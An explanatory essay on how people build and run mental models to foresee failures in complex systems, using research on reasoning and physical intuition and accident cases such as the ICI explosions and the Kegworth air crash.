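# Mental models for foreseeing system failures, and their use in designing safe systems

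## What a predictive mental model is, and why irreversible mistakes call for one

A mental model is a person's simplified representation of how a system works. People use it to explain what a machine or process is doing and to predict what it will do next. Mental simulation is running the model forward, step by step, to see where an action or event would lead. Mental models and simulation together allow people to avoid many disasters they have never experienced. They matter most in flying, surgery or running a chemical plant, where a mistake may leave no chance to try again.

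In simulated emergencies, some nuclear control room crews recognised that a step was wrong before they took it. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, filmed crews from two power plants in training simulators as they handled staged emergencies under written procedures. In one emergency, a total loss of the feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor, an early step sends the crew to a different procedure if the emergency cooling system (safety injection) has not started and is not needed. In three of twenty runs, the crew missed this instruction and read on. Two steps later, they reached an instruction to ensure "containment isolation", the automatic closing of pipes that lead out of the reactor building. In one crew, the reactor operator objected, "Wait a minute we don't have a CISA", using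 the initials for that isolation. The crews knew that isolation follows from safety injection, that injection had not started, and that the plant did not need isolating. All three stopped without isolating the building, went back and found the instruction they had missed.

At the British chemical company ICI, undoing a mistake caused an explosion that killed four men. According to a company safety newsletter in the archive of IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, an operator stopped the gas flow to a reactor by mistake, noticed, and restored it. By then the reactor held excess oxygen, and an explosion followed in the waste heat boiler downstream. Almost anyone would do the same if they reasoned "I shut it, so I should open it" without picturing what had happened inside the reactor in the meantime. The newsletter blamed bad design and missing protective equipment, not the operator.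 It remarked that engineers would never let the accidental closing of a valve burst a vessel; they would fit a relief valve. The designers could also have foreseen the explosion, and they had far more time to do so.

A failure mode is a particular way in which a part, a step or a whole system can go wrong, such as gas returning to a reactor that has filled with oxygen. An irreversible mistake is one whose result nobody can undo at a bearable cost, so nobody can use it as a trial to learn from. By this definition, a mistake that destroys a boiler is not irreversible if the company can afford to replace the boiler.

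### Where the idea comes from

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1896 that a reasoner forms a diagram of the situation and performs "mental experiments" on it, a passage that the online introduction *What are mental models?* treats as the first statement of the idea. The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, made it a hypothesis about the brain. He divided prediction into three steps. A person translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols; reasons from these to further symbols; and translates the result back into the world, by building the bridge or by recognising that the forecast has come true. Machines could already do this in his day. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations in the way the tide does, and Craik held that a model needs only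 this likeness of working, in the respects that matter at the moment. (Engineers now give some AI agents a comparable predictor, called a world model.)

Craik thought that an organism with a "small-scale model" in its head of the world and its own possible actions could use it to try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. His main example was a bridge designer, who can know that a bridge will carry a train without building a series of bridges and sending a train over each. He suggested that even animals can avoid danger by representing it beforehand, without needing "repeated bitter experience". He also recognized that any working model is bound to break down somewhere, because it is an analogy and differs from the thing it imitates.

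Forty years later, in 1983, two books titled *Mental Models* appeared. Philip Johnson-Laird's was a theory of reasoning. On his account, people reason mainly by imagining the possibilities that fit what they know, rather than by applying formal rules of logic. They accept a conclusion if it holds in every possibility they imagine and reject it if they find a counterexample. But people often stop after imagining one possibility, so someone about to open a valve may overlook a fatal one. The other book, a collection edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens, covered people's beliefs about particular things, including electric circuits, moving objects and Micronesian navigation.

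Donald Norman, in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, the opening chapter of that collection, had watched people use calculators, text editors, cameras and aircraft controls, and he found their models much messier than the elegant ones his fellow contributors described. The models were incomplete, and people could run them only to a very limited extent, forgot the details, and mixed up similar devices. They had habits they themselves called superstitions, and they pressed extra keys to avoid having to think. His calculator users pressed CLEAR several times before each new problem, even on machines that didn't need it, because following one rule for every machine saved them from remembering which ones did. Yet when a problem required clearing the display halfway through, one person was reluctant to press the key, unsure whether it would also erase the stored numbers. Little was at stake,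 but the caution was sensible. Norman observed that a mental model includes some sense of how far its owner can trust it, and this person held back on reaching that limit.

Norman also distinguished an engineer's accurate account of a device from the model in a user's head, and both from a researcher's description of that model.

In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) noted that engineers who study manual control had used the term "mental model" for at least twenty years, but that surprisingly few writers in any field had defined it. They proposed defining mental models by their function, as the mechanisms people use to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict its future states.

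These functions depend on one another, as another ICI accident in the IChemE archive illustrates. Operators were filling a plant while its vent valve was shut. The filling pump ran hot, and they thought it was faulty, but it actually could not push against the pressure that a second pump had built up. If they had explained the hot pump correctly, they would also have predicted that pressure was building with no way out, which would have given them a reason to stop. They did not stop, and there was an explosion.

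Rouse and Morris warned that if "mental model" covers everything a person knows about a system, researchers will end up concluding that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks", and they admitted that their own definition did not fully escape this problem. Their definition does not distinguish between working out a prediction and remembering it, a difference that matters a good deal for foresight. An operator who has memorised "never open this valve during start-up" and an operator who understands why will behave alike until somebody changes the pipework. After that, only the operator who understands can work out whether the rule still holds. In the sense that matters for mistakes nobody has yet made, a predictive mental model is one that lets a person predict the result of a step they have never taken or seen.

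### What a model keeps and what it loses

In *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research*, Doyle and Ford (1997) quote the engineer Jay Forrester's remark that nobody has a city or a country in his head, "only selected concepts and relationships". Because a mental model includes only some features of the real system, many different states of the system correspond to a single state of the model.

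The household thermostat is the best-known illustration. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about their heating and found two theories in use. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold the room at the setting. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap or a car's accelerator, so turning it further makes the furnace put out more heat. The feedback theory is close to how the thermostat works, but Kempton estimated from a few small surveys that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. The two theories can be compared on questions a householder might ask.

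| Question | Valve theory | Feedback theory | What happens, according to Kempton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a higher setting make the furnace produce heat faster? | Yes | No | No, it runs at one rate |
| Will someone coming in from the cold feel comfortable sooner with the dial set high at first? | Yes | No | Yes, because walls, furniture and clothes are still cold when the air is warm |
| Does colder weather call for a higher setting? | Yes | No | In many houses yes, because outlying rooms cool down |
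| Does turning the heat down at night save fuel? | Yes | No, as one husband reasoned | Yes, because a cooler house loses less heat |
| Must somebody keep adjusting the dial to hold the temperature steady? | Yes | No | No |

Both theories include the dial and the warmth of the room but leave out the walls, the draughts and the heat escaping through the roof. The husband in the fourth row understood the mechanism, but because his model left out heat loss, he supposed that reheating the house would use up whatever had been saved overnight. The valve theory gives the right answer to that question for the wrong reason. Kempton concluded that a theory good for designing thermostats need not be the best one for using them. That seems fair for thermostats, but it depends on which questions come up, and an emergency tends to raise unusual ones.

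A little notation shows when a simplification is safe. Let *s* be the real state of the system, *a* an action, and *F*(*s*, *a*) the state that really follows. Let *h* be the simplification, so that *h*(*s*) is what the person has in mind, and let *G* be the person's rule for what happens next. The prediction is right when

*G*(*h*(*s*), *a*) = *h*(*F*(*s*, *a*)),

that is, when simplifying first and then running the model gives the same answer as letting the world run and simplifying afterwards. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves relations in this way a homomorphism, and *A lattice theory approach to the structure of mental models* applies the idea to operators of complex systems, with errors arising where the causal links in the operator's head differ from those in the plant. Now suppose that two real states look the same in the model but lead to different results. No rule *G*,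 however carefully the person reasons, can be right about both. And if the harm concerns something that the model leaves out altogether, the equation can hold perfectly while the person sees nothing coming.

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers bulletin *Situational Awareness Is Key to Avoiding Errors* (2021) describes such a pair of states at a refinery in Baton Rouge, Louisiana. A valve would not open, so two operators took off its gearbox to turn the stem with a wrench. That does no harm on most valves of this type, but on this model the bolts that held the gearbox also held down the valve's top cap. When the operators turned the stem, the valve released its contents. The description "a valve of this type with a stuck gearbox" was adequate for most such valves, but it left out that this one's gearbox bolts also secured the cap.

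### Why trial and error is not enough

Someone with a wrong theory of how a thermostat works wastes some fuel and effort, but can test the theory any evening. Most practical knowledge grows through this kind of trial and error. The method works only if the learner survives the errors, and when a single error can end the trials, small risks add up quickly over repeated attempts.

Suppose that each trial carries a 2% chance of ruin, independently of the others. The chance of surviving one trial is 0.98, and the chance of surviving fifty is

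0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

So if a hundred plants each ran fifty such trials, about 64 would be lost. A plant's chance of survival falls below 50% at the thirty-fifth trial and to about 2% after two hundred. For a plant to have a 99% chance of surviving all fifty trials, the risk per trial would have to be about one in 5,000.

The operators of the 36 surviving plants have seen only success, but fifty clean runs are weak evidence of safety. If the true risk were 6% per trial, three times the figure above, a plant would still come through all fifty unharmed about 4.5% of the time. These operators cannot learn much about the danger from experience until it is too late to use what they learn. The assumption of equal, independent risks is a simplification. A crew that learns from near misses can reduce its risk over time, but to recognise a near miss it needs some idea of what nearly happened.

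People can also learn from other people's disasters, as industries with good accident records do, but how much this helps is open to argument. Chemical Processing's *Operator Training* describes the enormous effort to prevent a repeat of the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, where its writer worked afterwards. The changes went as far as moving one tank's indicator to the front of the control board. The writer concludes that complex systems rarely fail the same way twice. This is a practitioner's impression, and the ICI newsletters are partial evidence against it. The issue that describes the oxygen explosion also has an item headed "Pressing the wrong button again", the latest of several. Records help prevent simple slips like these, which do recur, but they help less with unfamiliar combinations of causes.

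Another option is to run the trial on a model, where a mistake does little harm. Craik's example was the liner *Queen Mary*, whose designers tested a model in a tank. Where a scale model or simulator exists, testing it is usually better than relying on imagination. But someone must still judge whether it behaves like the real thing in the respects that matter, and must think of the dangerous case before anyone can test it.

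Foresight requires more than predicting what a system will do from a known state and a chosen action. It also requires listing what could go wrong, which means thinking of which states and actions to make predictions about. The Baton Rouge operators probably failed at this step, since they could surely have predicted what happens to a valve with no bolts in its cap if they had realized they were holding one. Deciding whether to act is a separate task. The operators with the blocked vent found the valve shut, and stopping then would have prevented the explosion, but as the ICI writer put it, "the natural reaction is to carry on and get it open". Even with an accurate forecast and a full list of dangers, a person still has to decide how much risk to accept, and a limit that is sensible for a repeatable step may be reckless for one that cannot be repeated.

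## How people build a model of a system and run it forward

An operator's model of a plant comes partly from instructors and manuals, which name the parts and explain what they are for. Operators also learn what normally follows what by watching the plant, but watching alone seldom shows how something works. The householders Kempton studied had lived with thermostats for years and still held two different theories of how they work, because turning up the dial is followed by a warmer room under either theory.

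To conclude that one event causes another, rather than just precedes it, a person needs to know of a path by which the cause could reach the effect, such as a pipe or a wire, or be able to interfere and see what changes. A householder can turn a thermostat to maximum and time how long the room takes to warm up, but a chemical operator cannot safely shut the vent during filling to see what happens. As a result, people have often never tested the causal links that matter most for avoiding disaster.

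*Modelling human situation assessment* describes people using these links to reason back from effects to possible causes, and forward from a proposed action to its results. People also use the links to work out which information is worth looking for. At the ICI plant with the blocked vent, either a faulty pump or a blocked flow could have explained the hot pump, and checking the vent would have helped to show which.

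People also borrow links from systems they already know. To predict what happens when somebody steps into a brim-full bath, a person may remember a diver entering a very full swimming pool. People can also invent a case to borrow from. Clement (2009) studied experts thinking aloud and noticed that they had invented several of their analogies for the problem at hand. Analogy is quick and lets people say something about a machine they have never seen, but it also carries over whatever was true only of the old machine, as when the Baton Rouge operators treated an unusual valve as an ordinary one.

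Accounts of past failures are the remaining source, and they reach people unevenly. In Chemical Processing's *ShadowBox KO's Chemical Operator Skills Gaps*, a trainer named Borders says that mistakes happen as regularly at companies with zero-tolerance slogans as anywhere else, but the people involved become much less likely to tell management about them. Borders works for a firm that sells training, so he has an interest in this diagnosis, but it is plausible. New operators who don't hear about mistakes would form models of a plant that never fails.

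### Knowing how a system fails

Gary Klein, an American psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, began a project on petrochemical plants with the usual definition of a mental model, which covers only how a system works. He and his colleague Ron Besuijen did a field study of eight panel operators, the people who run a plant from its control room. These operators look after thousands of automated control loops, according to ShadowBox's *Troubleshooting Support for Petrochemical Operators*. The findings did not fit the usual definition, so Klein and Besuijen widened it to four parts. ShadowBox's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* shows them in a diagram. The table below applies the four parts to a plant like the one with the blocked vent.

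| Part of the model | Example for a plant that operators are filling |
|---|---|
| How the system works | Liquid comes in from the pump and pushes gas out through the vent |
| How the system fails | With the vent shut, pressure builds up and has no way out |
| Workarounds | If the level gauge sticks, the operator can estimate the level from how long the pump has run |
| Confusions | A pump straining against high pressure looks like a pump with a fault |

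Eight operators from one industry are too few to show how common such knowledge is, or whether people who have more of it make better predictions. The wider definition is also closer to the catch-all that Rouse and Morris warned against.

People simplify their models of a plant by leaving out things that never come into play in normal running, such as backflow, stuck gauges and the bolts inside a valve. Failures tend to come from these things, so somebody has to put them back in deliberately. This separate attention to failure would be unnecessary only if the model were complete, because people could then deduce how the plant will fail from how it works.

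Nuclear operators can hardly learn from real accidents, and their simulator courses cover only a limited range of faults. In *Structure of operators' mental models in coping with anomalies*, Takano, Sasou and Yoshimura (1997) asked how operators could handle faults that neither their training nor existing procedures cover. They went through records of simulator experiments with experienced operators, asking about the thinking and aims behind each action and remark. From the answers they built a general model with three functions. In this model, operators predict how the plant's condition will develop and choose preventive measures accordingly. They trace symptoms back to a cause and look for a remedy that removes it or prevents its effects. They also respond at once to some alarms with a stored rule of the form "if alarm A then action B".

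Only the first two functions can help with an anomaly that nobody has trained for, and they do so by recombining old knowledge. Takano and colleagues reconstructed this partly from operators' explanations of their own behaviour. It is therefore a researcher's description in Norman's sense, and may be tidier than what happened in the control room.

### Running the model

Klein's best-known work is about how experienced people use such knowledge when time is short. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed commanders of city fire crews about emergencies they had recently handled. The researchers looked for signs that the commanders compared options and found hardly any, and the commanders insisted that they did not compare options at all. They recognised what kind of fire they faced, and a typical response came to mind. If there was time, they imagined carrying it out to see whether anything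 important would go wrong.

Klein named this the recognition-primed decision model, and set it out in a chapter of Klein, Orasanu and colleagues' *Decision Making in Action* (1993). It has three levels of difficulty:

- In the easiest case, the person recognises the situation and acts.
- In a harder one, the person runs the action forward mentally and carries it out if the imagined run succeeds.
- In the hardest, the run breaks down. The person repairs the plan or drops it and tries the next most typical one, and if events have contradicted expectations, goes back and reconsiders what kind of situation it is.

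People take the first action that works when they imagine carrying it out, rather than searching for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing.

In one example, staff fighting a forest fire were using a key road to move crews to and from the fire line. One of them pointed out that a slight shift in the wind would bring the fire across the road. The others pictured this, saw that the danger was real, and moved the traffic to a less convenient road. They did this without listing the two roads' strengths and weaknesses.

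Recognition also gives people expectations that allow them to revise a wrong model. One commander arrived at a four-storey apartment building, saw no smoke from the front, and found a fire in the basement at the bottom of a laundry chute. He took it for a young fire climbing a shaft and sent crews to the first and second floors to stop it from above. He expected them to get above the fire in time, but they reported that it had already passed them. The commander returned to the front, saw smoke coming from under the roof, and worked out that it had travelled up the chute to the fourth floor and along the corridor. He gave up on putting the fire out, called a second unit and ordered a room-by-room search. The building was gutted, but everybody got out. His wrong model did little harm because it led him to a definite prediction that failed within minutes.

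Klein had expected fire commanders to reason from particular past fires, but they could rarely name one. Years of separate cases had apparently merged into a general sense of what is typical. This sense helps experts recognize a situation quickly, but presumably also makes it hard for them to notice when a case differs from the pattern in one important detail.

The evidence comes largely from what people said afterwards about their own decisions. Klein conceded that he could not rule out unconscious comparison of options, but argued that the burden of proof was on those who believed in it. He also thought it unlikely that anyone could carry out a formal analysis in less than a minute. His group found similar reasoning among army officers, intensive-care nurses and tournament chess players, so the account does not depend on firefighters alone. In this account, people with too little time act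 on recognition without first imagining how the action would play out, which is worrying when a mistake cannot be undone.

Mental simulations are also short. Klein, in *Sources of Power*, put their usual size at about three moving parts and six steps, a rule of thumb from the cases he collected rather than a measured limit of the mind. Experts who manage thousands of control loops evidently do not simulate them all; they pick the few factors that seem to matter. A simulation of this size will miss a danger that enters through a fourth factor or at the seventh step. Colleagues can check a mental simulation for omissions only if the person running it describes it aloud, whereas the author of a computer simulation has to write down its variables and the relations between them.

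### One piece at a time

Laboratory work on simple machines shows that people run a mental model one part at a time, following the chain of causes. The psychologist Mary Hegarty gave people a diagram of a rope threaded over several pulleys and asked which way one of them would turn when somebody pulled the free end. People took longer to answer about the middle pulley than the upper one, and longest about the lower one, which is furthest from the pull. If they had imagined all the parts moving at once, as they do in a real pulley system, they should have answered equally fast about every pulley. Hegarty reports in *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* that their eye movements fitted the same explanation. They looked at the pulley in question and at the parts between it and the pull, but not at the parts beyond it.

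That last observation matters for safety because a person who asks what an action will do to one component has no reason to imagine its effects further along. The ICI operator who restored the gas flow was presumably thinking about the reactor, but the explosion happened in the boiler downstream.

Working link by link also means that errors can build up. In the first experiment in *Individual differences in mental animation during mechanical reasoning* (Hegarty and Sims, 1994), 33 students judged sentences about two pulley systems. Their error rate was only 1% for one system and 3% for the other when the sentences described how the parts were connected, but 11% for both when the sentences described how a part would move. Students who did badly on a test of imagining folded paper made more errors the more parts they had to imagine moving, while those who did well stayed fairly accurate. Both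 groups broke the problem up in the same way, so the weaker students seem to have lost track of the chain rather than followed a different method.

A simple calculation shows how fast a chain can weaken. If a person gets each link right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting six in a row right is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74.

So someone who is rarely wrong about any single step would still make a mistake in about a quarter of six-step runs. In practice, the accuracy of people's predictions depends on much besides the length of the chain.

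People sometimes stop simulating a system once they find a rule that predicts what it will do. In a review of the field, Hegarty described experiments by Schwartz and Black in which people had to work out how a row of gears would move. They began by imagining each gear turning, then noticed that neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions, and after that applied the rule. Munoz Rubke (2025), in *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning*, gives a similar rule for two pulleys joined by an open, uncrossed belt, which always turn in the same direction. Rules like these save effort and are usually right, but it is easy to forget that the pulley rule applies only to uncrossed belts. If the belt is crossed, the pulleys turn in opposite directions. A person who can still simulate the system can catch this mistake if something prompts them to do so.

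Simulation can also draw on knowledge that people cannot put into words. In another of Schwartz's tasks, people had to say whether water would pour sooner from a wide glass or a narrow one if both were filled to the same height and tilted together. Most answered badly when they reasoned about it, but they were almost always right when they closed their eyes and tilted an empty or imaginary glass until the water would start to pour. They tilted further if they imagined molasses, and they failed if they did the task lying down, with the glass held sideways, because they could not ignore the real pull of gravity. So when an experienced operator feels that a step is wrong but cannot explain why, the feeling is worth considering. It is probably less trustworthy when the danger is something like the oxygen content of a gas, which nobody has handled the way they have handled a glass of water.

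People seem to decide what to include in a model while they are already running it. A real scene holds far more detail than working memory can, and *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) proposes that people build a reduced version as they go, adding objects when the simulation needs them. This account fitted people's behaviour better than rival models did, both in planning routes on a grid and in a task about physical events. Building a model this way saves mental effort, but something the simulation never reaches may never enter the model.

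### How a run goes wrong without anyone noticing

People who run a mental model with a missing link usually reach the end without noticing that they skipped anything. Their only warning comes when the system does something the model did not predict.

Even then, people can keep the model by explaining the surprise away. A strange reading may mean that either the model or the instrument is wrong, and since instruments do fail, blaming the instrument is often correct. The ICI operators had a reasonable explanation for their hot pump. Trouble starts when people explain away several surprises separately and nobody considers them together. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, discuss this failure to revise the model as "fixation" and "cognitive lockup". It is more dangerous when the situation keeps changing, partly in response to the person's own actions. Montgomery,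 Lipshitz and Brehmer draw this lesson from Burns's case study of a collision between two ships, whose commanders had to update their models under severe time pressure while each was changing the situation the other faced.

The opposite error is to give up an innocent explanation too soon because it is hard to imagine. In 1973 a Libyan airliner strayed over the Sinai desert, then under Israeli control. It seemed to prepare to land, then turned away to the west. According to Klein, the Israeli general in charge tried to imagine why a legitimate pilot would do this in good faith, found no plausible explanation, and concluded that the flight was not legitimate. He had it forced down. It was a lost passenger flight, and 108 people died. Klein remarks that even in retrospect it is hard to name a better way of deciding, which seems too generous. Failing to imagine an innocent explanation is weak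 evidence that there is none, because the model may be wrong. The aircraft was also already leaving.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave a name to the general habit of judging how likely something is by how easily one can imagine it: the simulation heuristic. They also used it to explain regret. In one of their stories, two men reach the airport half an hour late because of the same traffic jam. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Both expected to miss their flights and both did, but people think the second man will be more upset, because it is so easy to imagine him arriving a little sooner. The same ease can distort a forecast. A single vivid route to disaster may seem likelier than a dull combination of three small faults, and a disaster that nobody can picture may seem impossible. (The premortem, in which planners assume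 that their plan has failed and explain why, is an attempt to make failure easier to picture.)

### The Kegworth crash

All these weaknesses were present in the crash of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 on 8 January 1989. The aircraft was flying from London to Belfast when it crashed beside the M1 motorway near Kegworth, England, killing 47 of the 126 people on board. *When Mental Models Go Wrong* (Besnard, Greathead and Baxter, 2004) analyses the accident as a case in which the crew kept a false model because events happened to agree with it.

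A fan blade broke in the left engine as the aircraft climbed through about 28,000 feet. The pilots felt heavy shaking and smelled burning, and smoke entered the cockpit. When the captain asked which engine was causing the trouble, the first officer began to say the left, then said the right. The captain had his own reason to suspect the right engine. He believed it supplied the cabin air, so the smoke would come from it, but on this version of the 737 both engines supplied air.

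The pilots throttled back the right engine, which was the healthy one. The shaking and the smell eased almost at once, and they shut that engine down.

The pilots' model lacked the link between the shaking and the autothrottle, the system that adjusts engine power automatically. The captain had disengaged the autothrottle before throttling back. According to the official investigation, the damaged left engine then settled down, probably because the autothrottle was no longer driving it to hold its power. The pilots saw only that the symptoms had faded after they acted on the right-hand engine. Designers of automation have since given much attention to mode confusion, a related problem in which an operator is mistaken about what state an automatic system is in.

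A little probability shows how much depends on that link. Suppose that the pilots had started out evenly divided between the two engines, and that throttling back a faulty right engine would stop the shaking 95% of the time. If they thought the shaking had only a 5% chance of stopping when the fault was on the left, then its stopping should have made them

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 95%

sure that the right engine was at fault. But if disengaging the autothrottle gave a faulty left engine a 60% chance of settling, the same observation supports only

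0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%.

The numbers are invented, but the point holds for any such test. When people's model allows only one cause for a result, a coincidence looks like proof of that cause, so the pilots could become nearly certain of something false without reasoning badly.

Later evidence did little to change the pilots' minds. The vibration gauge for the left engine had gone to its maximum, but the dial was small, and the captain had learned on other aircraft not to trust such gauges. Between them the pilots had flown this version of the 737 for only 76 hours, and neither had practised on a simulator with its new instruments. The descent needed little power, so the left engine ran quietly enough to seem healthy. The captain began to review what they had observed, but radio traffic interrupted him. He told the passengers that there had been trouble with the right engine. Several people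 in the cabin had seen flames from the left one, but none of them told the pilots.

On the final approach, the pilots tried to increase power, and the left engine failed. They were a little over two nautical miles from the runway, too low and too slow to restart the other engine in time.

Knowing the outcome makes it easy to judge the Kegworth pilots harshly. Woods and colleagues count it among the basic premises of research on error that such knowledge biases judgement of how people acted, and that the same factors produce expertise and error. Like Klein's fire commanders, the pilots recognised a pattern, took a typical action and watched to see whether it worked. However, the commander at the apartment building had a prediction that could fail, and quickly did, while the pilots' prediction would have come true whichever engine was broken. They might have learned more by opening the right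 throttle again before shutting the engine down. If the engine had run smoothly, they would have had a reason to look at the other one while both were still turning.

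## How accurately people predict what a system will do

Accidents like the one at Kegworth are a poor guide to how well people predict, because investigators don't study the flights on which the pilots were right. Experiments give a fairer measure, since the researcher knows what the system will do and can score many people's predictions against it. People predict the behaviour of visible solid objects fairly well. They do worse with quantities that build up over time, and worst when the effects of an action are delayed or appear somewhere unexpected.

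### Falling blocks

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks each and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether each tower would fall. Everyone judged every tower six times. The researchers took up Craik's idea of a model in the head and proposed that it works like the physics program in a video game. A person sees only roughly where the blocks are, so they imagine several slightly different versions of the tower and let each one run. If *k* out of *n* runs end in a fall, the person's estimate of the probability is

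*k* / *n*.

(The researchers used a slightly finer measure, the average share of blocks that fell.)

Their computer version of this process shifted the blocks at random, typically by a fifth of a block's shorter side, and allowed for a push about as strong as a light tap. Its answers had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, which shows how well the theory describes people's judgments. To measure how well people predicted the towers, the researchers compared their ratings with the results of an exact simulation, and the correlation was 0.64. When the researchers converted the ratings to yes or no answers, people were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Participants did not improve, even though they saw the true outcome after each answer. The towers were hard to judge, though, and most piles in a kitchen or a warehouse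 are more obviously stable or unstable.

People rated one tower among the most likely to fall, although it was balanced just well enough to stand. Their error was reasonable, because nobody can see a block's position to the millimetre and almost every tower that looks like that one does fall. It was also the safer error for anyone deciding whether to park a pram beside the tower.

People could also handle scenes they were unlikely to have practised. Ten participants imagined someone bumping a table covered with red and yellow blocks, and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall to the floor. Their answers correlated 0.89 with the simulation's when they did not know the direction of the bump and 0.86 when they did, and they allowed for low barriers along the table's edges.

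Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the scatter in people's answers that each judgement rested on only about three to seven simulated runs. That is enough for a tower that will probably fall, but not for a rare failure. Suppose an outcome has a 2% chance of happening. The chance that it appears in none of five runs is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90,

so nine times out of ten the person does not imagine it at all. On the tenth occasion it appears once in five runs and looks like a 20% risk. A person working this way would tend to ignore rare dangers or greatly exaggerate them.

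### What people leave out of the simulation

*Conjunction-Fallacy Errors in Physical Reasoning* (Ludwin-Peery, 2020) reported that people rated two events happening together as more likely than one of them happening at all. Sixty people recruited online watched clips, less than a second long, of a sphere dropping towards a hole in the grass while a cannonball flew towards the sphere. On average, they gave the sphere a 37% chance of ending up on the grass. When they saw the same scene again, they gave a 45% chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. People who judged probability purely by counting runs of a mental simulation could not make this error, because every run that contains both events also contains each one.

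A second experiment, with 180 people and three wordings of the question, found the same gap of about seven percentage points, so a misunderstanding of the word "and" is unlikely to explain the error. A third experiment, with 100 people, found the error in three new kinds of scene, with gaps of roughly four to ten points. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports that some physical tasks produced the error and others did not.

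Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, offered a simple account. A question that mentions the cannonball makes people simulate it. A question that mentions only the sphere sometimes does not, even though the cannonball is in plain view. Let *s* be the chance that a person includes the cannonball, *h* the chance that it hits, *g*₁ the chance of grass after a hit and *g*₀ the chance of grass without one. The person's estimate for grass is then

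*s* × [*h* × *g*₁ + (1 − *h*) × *g*₀] + (1 − *s*) × *g*₀.

In an invented example, a sphere directly over the hole has *h* = 0.7, *g*₁ = 0.8 and *g*₀ = 0.05. The estimate for "hit, then grass" is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. Someone who always simulated the cannonball would put "grass" at 57.5%, which is consistent. If people simulate the cannonball only 87% of the time, their average estimate for "grass" drops to about 51%, which is impossible because it is lower than the estimate for "hit, then grass".

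The 87% figure best fitted the answers that 60 new participants gave about 15 scenes. The formula also predicted where the error would occur. On average across all the scenes, people rated the combination about six points lower than grass alone, as they should. But in the scenes most like the original ones, they rated it nine points higher. The fit was not perfect, and Bass and colleagues could not tell whether a few people habitually left out the cannonball or everyone did so occasionally.

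In *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues go further and question whether simulation is a plausible theory of physical reasoning at all. For the cannonball, partial simulation seems the better explanation, because it accounts for both the scenes people get right and those they get wrong. It is less clear how partial simulation would explain another scene, a motionless tower, where the added statement was only about the weight of a block already in the tower.

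Before a dangerous step, the wording of a question can determine what a person includes in their mental simulation. An operator who asks "Will the tank overflow?" may leave out a pump that nobody has mentioned. The operator can include it by asking "Could the pump keep running and the tank overflow?"

Recent work suggests that people struggle to imagine more than one object moving at a time. In nine experiments with 313 people in total, *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025) tested how well people could continue an object's motion in their heads after an animation stopped. With one object, their estimates were close to the truth. With two, their answers fitted a model that moves one object and then the other better than a model that moves both together. A co-author put the imagination's capacity at one object in the Harvard Gazette article *Researchers uncover surprising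 limit on human imagination* (2025). Strong cues that the two objects belonged together helped, but did not remove the limit. This agrees with Hegarty's finding that people work through a pulley system one part at a time. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) proposes that people also simulate only a short stretch of motion, then switch to rules of thumb when continuing would take too much effort.

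Inaccurate predictions matter little while a person can keep looking at the scene. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* reanalysed an experiment in which people planned a route through a maze whose walls stayed hidden until the mouse moved over them. People mostly uncovered walls that would block the route they were planning. This is an efficient way to plan, but two features of the tasks helped. Objects affected each other only when they were close together, and people could inspect the scene whenever they needed to. A chemical plant has neither feature, since a closed valve can raise the pressure three floors away and nobody can look inside the pipe.

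### Quantities that build up

Water in a tank, heat in a reactor and debt in a company's accounts all accumulate. The amount present, which system dynamics researchers call the stock, depends on the whole history of what has flowed in and out:

stock now = stock at the start + total inflow − total outflow.

In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) gave MIT students graphs of the water entering and leaving a bathtub and asked them to sketch how much water it would hold over time. The task requires only adding and subtracting. According to *Building Blocks of Dynamic Systems*, only 36% of the students got it right.

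The usual mistake is to draw the stock's graph with the same shape as the flow's. For example, a tank might hold 100 litres at the start and drain at a steady 10 litres a minute while somebody gradually closes the inlet valve.

| Minute | Inflow (litres) | Outflow (litres) | Change | Level at end of minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 10 | +8 | 108 |
| 2 | 16 | 10 | +6 | 114 |
| 3 | 14 | 10 | +4 | 118 |
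| 4 | 12 | 10 | +2 | 120 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | −2 | 118 |
| 7 | 6 | 10 | −4 | 114 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | −6 | 108 |

The water level rises for four minutes and starts to drop only once less water is coming in than going out. People who get this wrong typically say that the level falls from the beginning, because the inflow does. If the tank can hold 115 litres, it overflows during the third minute, while an operator who makes this mistake believes that the danger is already passing.

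Sterman later devised a version in which a graph shows how many people enter and leave a department store during each of 30 minutes. In later studies, more than 90% of participants could read off when the most people entered and when the most left, but fewer than half could work out when the store was fullest or emptiest. To find when it was fullest, they only needed to find where the line for leaving crosses above the line for entering and stays there.

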